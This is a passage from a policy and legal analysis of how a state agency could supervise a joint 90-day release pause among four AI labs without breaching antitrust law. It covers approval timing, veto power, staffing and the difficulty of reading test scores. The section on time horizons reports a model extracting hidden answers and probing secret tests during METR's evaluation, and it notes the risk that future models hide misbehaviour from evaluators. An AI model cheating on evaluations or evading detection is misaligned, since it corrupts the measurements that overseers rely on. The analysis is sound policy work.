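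The bill would also give labs that qualified a defence to many of the state claims that a California approval might leave open. Its definition of antitrust law comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones.

#### Why a state can't do the same

Congress wrote the Sherman Act, so it can make exceptions on any reasonable conditions. It can require only a letter to the Justice Department, just as it already limits damages against research joint ventures that notify the antitrust agencies. Congress can also exempt purely private conduct without treating that conduct as the government's own.

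A state can't amend a federal statute, and federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A state can protect private companies from federal antitrust law only by making their restraint of trade its own policy, and the companies show that it has done so by proving that the state actively supervises the restraint.

A California law that copied the U.S. Senate bill but had labs send their notices to state officials would therefore give the labs very little protection from federal antitrust law. The officials would have no duty to assess the notices and no power to reject the agreements' terms. The state's attorney general might be able to sue, but if that power went unused, it would not count as supervision any more than the unused powers in Wisconsin did.

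The sceptic's preferred solution, an exemption from Congress on notice alone, would be simpler for the labs but could leave their customers with weaker protection. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Under state supervision, a disinterested official must review a restraint before it becomes immune. The Schiff-Banks bill relies mostly on the threat of a later lawsuit, which is less effective if the restraint is secret.

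#### Where the bill stands

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Just Security described it as a proposal in August 2026. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on an attempt to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill. Also in September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, which made quick action on AI unlikely. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might enact.

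Congress does not appear to have displaced state AI laws either. However, a House draft from June would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Such a law could end a state's supervision of a pause in training, even if its agency had supervised the pause carefully.

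## Which decisions the state must review, when, and with what power to refuse

The four labs would sign one contract, but somebody would have to make at least six decisions under it: which test to use, what score triggers a pause, whether a model has reached that score, which rival models to hold back, whether to extend the pause if the danger remains, and when to lift it. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The four labs have settled only some of these points.

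The U.S. Supreme Court requires officials to review "particular anticompetitive acts", and the demanding and flexible views differ on how many of the six decisions this covers. Officials can review the contract once if it is the act, but if each pause is an act, they must decide again every time a model fails the test. A sceptic would add that the state could supervise too little at each extra decision.

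The precedents suggest that whether the state must review a decision depends on how much judgement the labs exercise in making it. Oregon's general support for peer review did not cover one surgeon's exclusion, because his competitors made that decision themselves. By contrast, a statute that fixed a shop's markup at 12 per cent might need no later review. FTC staff take a similar view of "ministerial" acts, which leave no room for discretion. Their example is a licensing board that rejects an applicant for a chauffeur's licence who has not sent in the diploma and $500 cheque that a statute requires.

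Once officials have properly approved a rule, their approval probably covers later decisions that only apply it, but not decisions in which the labs use judgement. No court appears to have ruled on a state-approved pacing agreement, so this conclusion and those that follow from it about the four labs are inferences from precedent.

### The six decisions

Suppose labs A, B, C and D agree on a test of 50 simulated cyber-attacks and set the capability threshold at 30 successes. The state approves the rules in their contract once and lets the labs apply them. That approval would probably cover only some of the labs' decisions.

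| Decision | Who decides under the contract | Is approving the rulebook enough on the demanding view? | On the flexible view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | The four labs, when they sign | Yes, after a full review of the test | Yes, if an official judged the test on its merits |
| Setting the threshold | The four labs, when they sign | Yes, if the file explains why 30 is right | Yes, if an official judged the number on its merits |
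| Declaring that a model has crossed it | The lab that built the model | Probably not | Yes, with immediate notice and spot checks |
| Extending the pause to similar models | Unsettled | Probably not | Only if the rulebook defines similarity by a measurement |
| Prolonging the pause | Unsettled | No | Only for a fixed extension with a fixed trigger |
| Lifting the pause | Nobody, because it expires after 90 days | Yes, unless release depends on someone's judgement | Yes, unless release depends on someone's judgement |

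#### The test and the threshold

Officials can review the test and the threshold together, before the contract takes effect. They would need to see the 50 tasks, the scoring procedure and the alternatives the labs rejected. They should also ask which lab the choice favours, since a lab whose models write well but are poor at hacking loses little by agreeing to a hacking test.

The threshold needs closer attention because a small change can decide who has to stop. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an opinion newsletter piece, argues that a company that helps set a threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model clears it. Suppose the labs choose the number by majority vote, B's next model scores 33, and nobody else's scores above 28. A threshold of 30 stops only B, and a threshold of 35 stops nobody. If they choose 30, the agency can't tell whether the other labs were worried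 about the danger or about competition from B unless it sees every lab's scores, including those for unreleased models, and knows who proposed each number. This argument is about incentives and is not evidence that any lab has rigged a threshold.

State enforcement would not protect the labs from antitrust liability if no official had reviewed the number. Suppose the state checks every test result and fines any lab that releases a model above the threshold. It would still be enforcing a number the labs had supplied, as California did with wine prices in *Midcal*. The inspectors would check whether the labs had obeyed the threshold, but no official would have considered whether 30 was the right one.

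Fining labs that never signed would be worse. Ryan Baasch, a White House official, said in March that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A contract among four would leave at least one outside. If the state bound that lab to its rivals' number, it would be copying the rule in *Midcal*, which let one California wholesaler's posted price bind all the others in its area. This comparison is probably the safest of the inferences about the four labs.

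The approval also covers only the test that officials saw. If the rulebook lets the labs replace tasks that have become too easy for their models, each update could make the threshold easier or harder to reach without anyone in the state government noticing. On either view, each new version should require officials' approval.

#### Declaring that a model has crossed

Under the contract, A tests its own model and announces the result. If the rulebook fixes the procedure and the score is a simple count, the announcement is close to a ministerial act. Under the flexible view, immediate notice to the agency and occasional checks of the test record and the model version A used would then be enough. But scores can be ambiguous, and this argument weakens as A gets more room to interpret them.

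Under the demanding view, an official would probably have to confirm each result before the other labs had to stop. The lighter review that FTC staff accepted for disciplining one person would not fit well here, because there are so few frontier labs that holding back even one lab's model could affect a large part of the market. In one of the staff's examples, a board suspends one electrician in a market of several hundred. The staff also warned that a pattern of disciplinary actions against several people can have a substantial effect.

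#### The rivals' similar models

The promise by the other three labs is the hardest part to approve in advance. Suppose A's model scores 31 and B has an unreleased model that scores 24. A, C and D call B's model similar because B trained it in much the same way. If those three can decide, B's competitors control whether B may sell its product, which is roughly what happened to the surgeon in Oregon. An official would have to see B's results, hear B's objections and find some reason to expect the same danger from B's model. Under either view, approving the word "similar" in advance would not count as approving that decision.

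The rulebook could instead define a similar model as one that scores at least 25 on the same test. Objective tests would leave state officials less to review, and Felstead thinks they would also help the argument for a shared auditor. Under the demanding view, officials might still have to confirm each case.

The definition also lets A's score delay B's release. Last week B could have released a model that scores 26, but this week it can't because A's model scored 31. The agency must explain why B has to wait even though B's model hasn't changed.

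The labs may have a good answer, such as that A's result might reveal a method of attack that weaker models can also use. Their reason may instead be commercial. If B can release its model while A waits, A loses customers for reporting its result honestly, and labs will have less reason to be honest next time. A state could adopt that reasoning as its own policy, but it would have to do so knowingly, because it would be protecting A from competition. An agency file that discussed only the danger of B's model would not show that any official had approved the commercial reason.

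#### Prolonging and lifting the pause

If the danger remains on day 91 and the labs agree among themselves to wait another 90 days, they have created a new restraint that no official has reviewed. Under the flexible view, one extension written into the rulebook might be acceptable, such as 30 more days if a retest still gives 30 or more successes. A longer or vaguer extension needs a new decision from the state.

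To make that decision, officials would want to know how the labs had used the first 90 days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an example of how developers can use such time. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. An agency could ask how many of the flaws that A's model exploits had been fixed, and how many more software makers could fix in another 30 days. If the labs had spent the pause preparing their launches, an extension would be hard to justify.

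Letting the pause expire needs no approval, because it restores competition. A problem would arise if the labs copied Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which work resumes only when the models meet stated safety thresholds. If those thresholds leave room for judgement, somebody must decide whether A's safeguards are good enough, and A's rivals should not make the final decision. FTC staff describe an electricians' board with four outside members and three electricians, where new rules need five votes. The staff think this board needs supervision because the electricians can block new rules despite being a minority. A committee that decided when to release models would need supervision for the same reason if the labs' representatives could block a release, even if state officials held most of the seats.

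### How quickly the state would have to act

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times", though not always between companies. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead to OpenAI's o1. Some of the changes were also within the margin of error, and counting only clear changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

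Even so, a state agency would struggle with this pace. A 30-day filing period would use up more than half of a typical lead. Only two of the 17 models led for more than 90 days, so the labs' pause would outlast almost every lead since GPT-4's. Wisconsin's insurance office had only three major filings to review in eleven years and still fell behind. The Wisconsin case reached the courts because supervision had failed, so it doesn't show how fast a good agency could work.

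Because of the turnover, a pause could also change who is ahead. If B has the best model on sale when A's stronger model triggers a pause, B could keep the lead 90 days longer. The agency therefore needs to know which lab is ahead when each pause starts.

Pauses could also overlap. The contract stops releases but not development, so the labs would keep building and testing new models during a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model crosses the threshold every 49 days, the median length of a lead. A's model starts a pause on day 0, B's starts another on day 49, and C's starts a third on day 98. If all three models count as similar, A can't release its model on day 90, because B's pause runs to day 139 and C's to day 188. An agency that thought it had approved a 90-day delay would have approved one of more than six months, without anyone deciding to extend it. The agency should insist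 on a limit to how long any one model can wait.

Annual reviews of the rulebook might also be too slow. At a rate of one new leading model every seven weeks, about seven would appear between reviews. A threshold that applies to one unusual model in January might apply to every new model by December.

### Four ways to time the approval

FTC staff say supervision must come before the restraint takes effect. They cite no case for this, and timing is not one of the Supreme Court's four constant requirements, but a state can avoid the dispute by reviewing the restraint first. The most important difference between possible designs for state review is what happens if officials do nothing.

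| Design | If officials do nothing | Demanding view | Flexible view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing with deemed approval after 30 days | The pause takes effect | Fails without a documented review on the merits | Fails unless the labs can prove that an official reviewed the merits |
| Prior approval | The pause never starts | Passes with a full file | Passes with a recorded decision on the merits |
| Provisional approval with prompt review | The pause never starts, or lapses if nobody confirms it | Doubtful for the provisional period | Probably passes |
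| Review after the fact | The pause runs its course | Fails | Probably fails |

*Ticor* did not forbid deemed approval, but Justice O'Connor predicted in her dissent that the ruling would probably eliminate it in practice. A state could avoid the problem of proof by reversing the default, so that a filing lapses on day 30 unless an official has approved it and given reasons. The labs, which benefit from slow officials under deemed approval, would then have a motive to supply their evidence quickly.

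Prior approval works well for the rulebook because the labs can file it months before any model comes near the threshold, so a slow and thorough review does little harm. It works much less well for individual pauses. If A's model crosses the threshold on Wednesday and B plans to launch a similar one on Friday, even a two-week review would come too late.

Provisional approval could cover that gap. An official would look at A's result and B's model, decide within a day or two whether a short pause served the state's policy, and, if so, approve it for perhaps 14 days. A fuller review would follow, and the pause would lapse unless the official confirmed it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this design. It would probably satisfy the flexible view, because an official who can refuse makes a real decision at the start. The first 14 days would be doubtful under the demanding view, because the official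 would have approved them on limited information.

The labs would at least risk less in damages during those 14 days. Using the earlier invented figures, a 14-day pause would expose them to about $28 million in trebled damages, compared with $180 million for the full 90 days.

Review after the fact is the weakest design. Even Volokh, who would accept it, would let injured parties sue until officials had finished their review, and by then B may have missed its chance to take the lead. The labs also can't count on state courts to supervise in the agencies' place. In *Ticor*, as in the Oregon case, the Supreme Court held that the limited judicial review available did not make up for state agencies' failure to supervise.

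A state would therefore do best to require both prior approval of the rulebook and provisional approval of each pause that affects more than one lab. The flexible view requires less review when every term is measurable, but the extra review would protect the labs if a court later found that the rulebook left more discretion than its drafters had realized.

### What a real veto includes

*North Carolina Dental* requires a supervisor to have the power to "veto or modify" particular decisions. The "or" suggests that either power might be enough, but an agency that can only accept or reject the whole contract is in a weak position. If the labs propose a 90-day joint pause and the agency thinks 45 days is enough, it must either approve the 90 days or leave the labs with no joint pause, and officials worried about cyber-attacks will be tempted to approve. An agency with the power to modify could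 shorten the pause to 45 days. The contract would then have to specify whether a lab that dislikes the change may leave.

Officials also need the power to demand information and to withhold approval until they get it, which Montana's officials failed to do with the title insurers. An agency could pause its review period until the labs answer. It must be able to examine any evidence that turns out to be important, unlike the Connecticut official who could not question expenses. For the four labs, that evidence would include results for unreleased models, launch schedules and the emails in which they settled on 90 days.

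No court has ruled that officials must be able to end a pause early, and a court might uphold a short fixed pause without that power. But the Supreme Court requires the state to keep "ultimate control" over the private conduct. If officials learned on day 20 that A's engineers had fixed the problem, but the state could do nothing until day 90, it would be hard to claim such control. For a pause with no end date, the state probably needs the power to end it.

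The labs must also be able to prove that officials used their powers. Dated questions from officials, the labs' answers and a note on the alternatives could be enough, even in a year when officials reject nothing because the labs filed a good contract. FTC staff describe an electricians' board whose outside members routinely defer to the electricians, and whose minutes show that those members know little about the board's business. The staff might conclude that the electricians were making the decisions. If a state agency's minutes looked like that, the labs would have trouble claiming that the state had made the decisions.

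Good records would also protect the officials. Justice O'Connor pointed out that private lawsuits could force regulators to testify and answer claims that they had not done their jobs.

### Emergencies

If A finds on a Sunday night that its model can break into hospital networks, it can stop at once, because a lab acting alone makes no agreement. OpenAI did something similar after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its wider development.

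The subscribers' lawsuit does not challenge such pauses. In the complaint, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The contract should therefore treat the developer's own pause separately from the other labs' pauses. A would stop at once, warn the agency and the other labs about the danger without revealing its release plans, and let the agency decide whether B, C and D must wait too. If a court later found the state's supervision inadequate, A could also argue that it would have withheld its model anyway, so the agreement caused customers no loss on that model.

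However, one lab's pause achieves little if the others carry on. Anthropic has said that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause training for six months, and none did.

B might still follow A's example for its own reasons. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between rivals as a Section 1 violation. But if A phones B and offers to stay stopped as long as B does, and B accepts, they have made an agreement.

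OpenAI's charter is an example of how a unilateral pause could turn into a joint one. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, so carrying out the promise might create an agreement to restrict output.

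For a joint pause in an emergency, a state could have an official on call to give provisional approval. Federal officials have worked quickly in the past. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department expedited business review letters for medical suppliers that wanted to collaborate, according to ProMarket, a competition-policy publication. But those suppliers were trying to speed up the production and distribution of protective equipment and medication, whereas the labs would be withholding a product. The department also had to say only that it did not intend to sue, while a state official would have to decide that the pause was good policy.

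The official could instead order a pause, if the legislature had granted that power. The Supreme Court said that *Ticor* did not concern decisions that a government makes without private participation, and Felstead sees no antitrust violation when labs obey a legal requirement to pause. In an emergency, an order is therefore probably safer for the labs under antitrust law than an approved agreement. But the official would have to make the decision independently, because if the labs settled the terms and the official signed them unread, a court could still treat the pause as a private agreement.

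## The staff, access and expertise a state agency would need

Even officials with full power to question and reject the four labs' contract would need to understand the labs' evidence. No court has said how much expertise a supervising agency must have, and the FTC did not count Kentucky's one-person staff against the movers. But under *Ticor*, the test is whether officials exercised independent judgment, and the party claiming immunity has to prove that they did. If the labs say that 30 successful attacks out of 50 is a dangerous score, and nobody at the agency can tell whether that is true, the agency can only rely on the labs' judgment.

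A state agency can be small, and can even reach the wrong answer, as long as its officials can form their own view of the evidence, because the Supreme Court does not ask whether a state regulates well. On a demanding view of active supervision, the officials would probably have to repeat some of the labs' tests, while on a more flexible view, a few specialists who can read a test record and order a rerun might be enough. A sceptic would doubt that a state could meet either standard.

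### Five tasks

To supervise the 90-day pause, the agency would have to do roughly five things:

1. Judge the effect on competition. Economists and antitrust lawyers would work out who gains and who loses from a pause, using launch plans and sales figures that the labs can't show one another.
2. Check the labs' evaluations and repeat some of them. Engineers would examine the test, the scoring rules and the full record of a run, and then rerun a sample.
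3. Get secure access to unreleased models. This should include versions without the usual safeguards, which can hide what a model is able to do.
4. Assess safeguards. If a lab asks to end a pause early because its model now refuses to help with attacks, somebody has to try to get around the refusals.
5. Detect breaches. A lab might test a weakened version of its model, or release a similar model without reporting its score. The labs might also use their safety meetings to discuss prices.

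A large state can already do the first of these tasks. California's attorney general, for example, has an antitrust section (California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda*, 2026). The other four are new to state governments and difficult for national ones. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), evaluating a frontier model takes access to the model, up-to-date methods and the kind of talent that developers employ, and the US government currently has none of these. It does have classified intelligence and secure computers, but evaluators can't readily use them without clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

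The agency needs specialists, for example to test safeguards. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A less skilled official might have given up after an afternoon and concluded that the safeguards worked.

### Why officials can't simply read off a score

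Two measurements from 2026 suggest that a state often could not avoid most of this work just by approving a test and a threshold and then checking which side of the threshold each model falls on.

#### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its interim submissions to find out what the task's secret tests contained.

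The result depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

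METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, because it also looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The four labs' test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose A's model carries out 26 of the 50 simulated attacks properly and gets credit for 8 more by finding the answers in the test software. The contract does not say how to count those 8. If they count as failures, the score is 26 and nobody has to pause. If they count as successes, the score is 34 and the pause begins. If the labs discard them, the model has succeeded in 26 of 42 attempts, or 62 per cent, just above the 60 per cent implied by the threshold of 30 out of 50.

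METR's usual practice might be the wrong one here, because a model that breaks into the software that grades it has shown some of the hacking ability that worries the labs. An official would have to decide whether such cheating is evidence of danger, and a lawyer or economist probably couldn't do so without technical help.

#### Two scores from one puzzle test

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember.

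The standard harness, which is the same for every developer, let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. The gap was widest when ARC Prize set the model's reasoning effort to "low". At that setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98 per cent with the other.

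OpenAI had complained about the same thing in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could retain its reasoning and compress conversations. There was still confusion when Astra came out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the older model's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison.

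Both harnesses are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different developers, and the other to find out what a model can do with its own developer's tools. The four labs would have a harder choice, because their test has to both be fair between competitors and detect danger. A common harness is fairer, but it could miss an attack that a customer with better software could carry out. If each lab picks its own harness, a lab that wants to stay below 30 could easily do so by picking a weak one.

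The gap won't always be this large, and neither of these tests measures hacking skill. But the UK institute has found a related problem with cyber tests, warning in July that low-budget ones can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The rulebook can reduce the difficulty by fixing the harness, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating in advance, but it can't remove the difficulty entirely, because nobody can list every way a future model might cheat. A lab's announcement of its own score will therefore often involve more judgment than a simple count would, and an official who reviews it will need the full record of the run. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, made a similar point in the Associated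 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), saying that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

### What national institutes have

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best model for the technical side of a state agency. It tests leading AI models before release, and says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

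The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends on the companies' cooperation, but it still seems to get results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by the institute but none found by its American counterpart.

That counterpart, part of the US Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses the old name. Transformer puts its funding this year at about $15 million, including a loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Without the loan, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth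 of the British budget, according to the Associated Press.

Many regard CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that CAISI also has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the agreements are voluntary, and no company or federal official has a legal duty to listen to its advice. CAISI had apparently tested Mythos and Fable only days before the government imposed export controls on them in June, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

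A state agency with technical skill but no authority would fail the *North Carolina Dental* requirements. As they stand now, neither the British institute nor CAISI could supervise the four labs, because neither can reject the labs' contract.

The EU AI Office comes closer to combining the two. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through this office, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the office uses them, and the number of its staff who can evaluate frontier models is unconfirmed. The office also enforces duties that EU law places on each developer, rather than deciding whether to approve agreements between competitors, as a state agency would.

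### What California and New York have

California's SB 53 gives most of its reporting work to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, fires and other disasters. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a legislative analysis of the bill. Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. By default they do this every three months, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

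None of this requires Cal OES to judge whether a model is safe. According to the Legislature's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about their safety practices. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but Cal OES has no power to tell them the explanation is inadequate. Cal OES is limited in the same way as Oregon's medical board, which received notices about surgeons but could not overturn a hospital's decision.

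Cal OES has 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget for 2026–27, but most of the money goes to grants and disaster funding. Its most relevant unit is probably the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The number of Cal OES staff who work on SB 53 is unconfirmed. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, sought $4.3 million for SB 53 and other new legislative mandates and expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

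New York has chosen an agency better suited to this work. The Department of Financial Services already examines banks and insurers, so it is used to handling companies' confidential records. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office in the department to oversee large developers, which must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office's staffing and budget are unconfirmed, and its job is to oversee individual developers. Like Cal OES, it would need a new statute before it could approve or reject a pause.

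California came closer to building an expert body in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models and placed obligations on developers, computing providers and auditors. CSIS counts the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely among its most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and CSIS finds that states have since passed only lighter laws, close to what the companies already do. Supervising joint pauses would take a stronger agency than any of these laws provides. The companies might resist such supervision less than they resisted SB 1047, though, because only labs that wanted immunity would have to submit an agreement.

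### Seeing the labs' secrets without spreading them

The agency would hold information that the labs guard closely, including test results for unreleased models, launch dates and descriptions of attacks that still work. Copies of the models would be even more valuable, but the agency can avoid holding them by running its tests through a secure connection or at the lab's offices.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the kind of access outside evaluators can already get. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR warned that this access might not be enough in future. If later models appear to misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and checking for this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

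METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A state agency could not accept the same terms. If one of the four labs could stop the agency from publishing its reasons, or from relying on a particular test result, that lab would have some control over the state's decision. The agency therefore needs a statutory right of access.

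Public-records law creates a risk that the agency will have to disclose too much. In California and New York, government records are public by default, with exceptions that can cover trade secrets. SB 53 also exempts developers' incident reports and risk summaries from California's public-records act. That exemption would not clearly cover the agency's file on a joint pause, so a statute on joint safety agreements should include its own.

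A broad exemption from disclosure could hide the evidence that supervision took place. Under SB 53, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Khan criticises similar wording in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, because the categories are broad enough to cover almost anything and the company decides what falls within them. She thinks companies should give a regulator the full version in confidence, and that someone other than the company should settle disputes over redactions.

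For the four labs, the agency would need to keep an unredacted file supporting its public decision. Officials would also have to keep each lab's material from the other three. If Lab A's staff learned Lab B's release date from a badly redacted document, the supervision itself would have helped competitors coordinate.

The labs would need to show a court the file to prove their immunity, so the statute should let them and the agency produce it under a court order that limits who may read it.

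### Could a state build this capacity?

There is good evidence that a state agency would find it hard to recruit technical staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the congressman who questioned him, thought the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. A state agency would compete with both the federal government and the labs for the same people.

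California's record with large technical projects isn't encouraging either. Cal OES has been planning a digital replacement for the state's emergency telephone system since at least 2010. It expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million on the replacement since 2019, mostly on monthly running costs. The Legislature's budget analysts complained that Cal OES had not explained how serious the new system's faults were or whether its new plan would fix them.

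However, that project involves about 450 dispatch centres, and supervising the four labs is a much smaller job. The British institute and CAISI work on many more risks than cyber-attacks, so their budgets are not a good guide to what a state needs for one contract.

The cost of testing is probably manageable. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses, and the twelve runs cost about $360,000 in total. If seven new leading models appeared in a year, testing them all to that extent would cost around $2.5 million. Serious cyber tests may cost several times more. If the agency also hired 20 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads (an invented figure), it would spend $8 million on staff and $10.5 million in all. That is roughly CAISI's regular budget, and about 2 per cent of what California's General Fund contributes to Cal OES. The labs could cover the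 agency's costs through fees, provided that paying gave them no say over its decisions.

Cost is therefore a weak objection for a state as rich as California, but a strong one for most others. Finding the 20 people is harder. It helps that several leading labs are based in California, but the best candidates may own shares in one of them, and officials with a stake in a lab can't safely supervise it. The agency would have to make recruits sell their shares before they started, and some would refuse.

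The agency would also have to hire early, because an official who must decide within a day or two whether B's model should wait can't spend that time arranging access and learning how the test works. A state could pass a good statute in January and still have nobody able to apply it when the first model crossed the threshold in June. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's federal proposal, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The safest rule for the four labs is that no joint pause can begin until the agency is ready to review one.

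### Could it borrow from Washington or London?

A state could save much work by using CAISI's findings, but they have become harder to use. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. By November it had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to the White House informally.

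The federal government may not want to help a state agency. CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CAISI could still share its results privately with a state, but nothing obliges it to, and a later administration could end the arrangement.

The British institute looks like a more willing partner. It shares its results with the companies it tests, and it has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI on research and testing. A state could seek a similar agreement, or the four labs could promise to pass on whatever the institute tells them about their models. The federal government could interfere with this too. Export controls in June blocked non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, and a similar order could shut out a foreign institute and some of the state's own staff just as a dangerous model appeared.

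Borrowed findings would also cover only part of what the state has to decide. If a British report showed that A's model can break into hospital networks, state officials would still have to determine for themselves whether B's weaker model should wait as well, whether 90 days is the right length, and what customers would lose.

Nothing in the cases stops officials from relying on another body's tests if they understand the tests and make the decision themselves. Relying on those tests takes fewer people than repeating them all. A small technical staff could read a full British report, ask how the institute had treated cheating and which harness it had used, and rerun the most important tests. If CAISI told the state that a model was dangerous without giving its reasons, the staff would have nothing to check, and an official who approved a pause on that basis would have trouble showing any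 independent judgment.

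## Whether independent auditors can do part of the state's review

If a state agency can't hire enough specialists, it could use the findings of private ones. Illinois will require large frontier labs to commission yearly safety audits from 2028, California is setting up a system for recognising AI auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These auditors and evaluators could do much of the testing behind the four labs' 90-day pause. They can't give the state's approval, though, because their decisions would still be private ones.

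Legislators wrote the new laws to check individual developers' safety, not to supervise agreements between developers. So the laws fall short of active supervision, and a state that wanted to use them for the four labs would have to add a lot to them.

### What California and Illinois have set up

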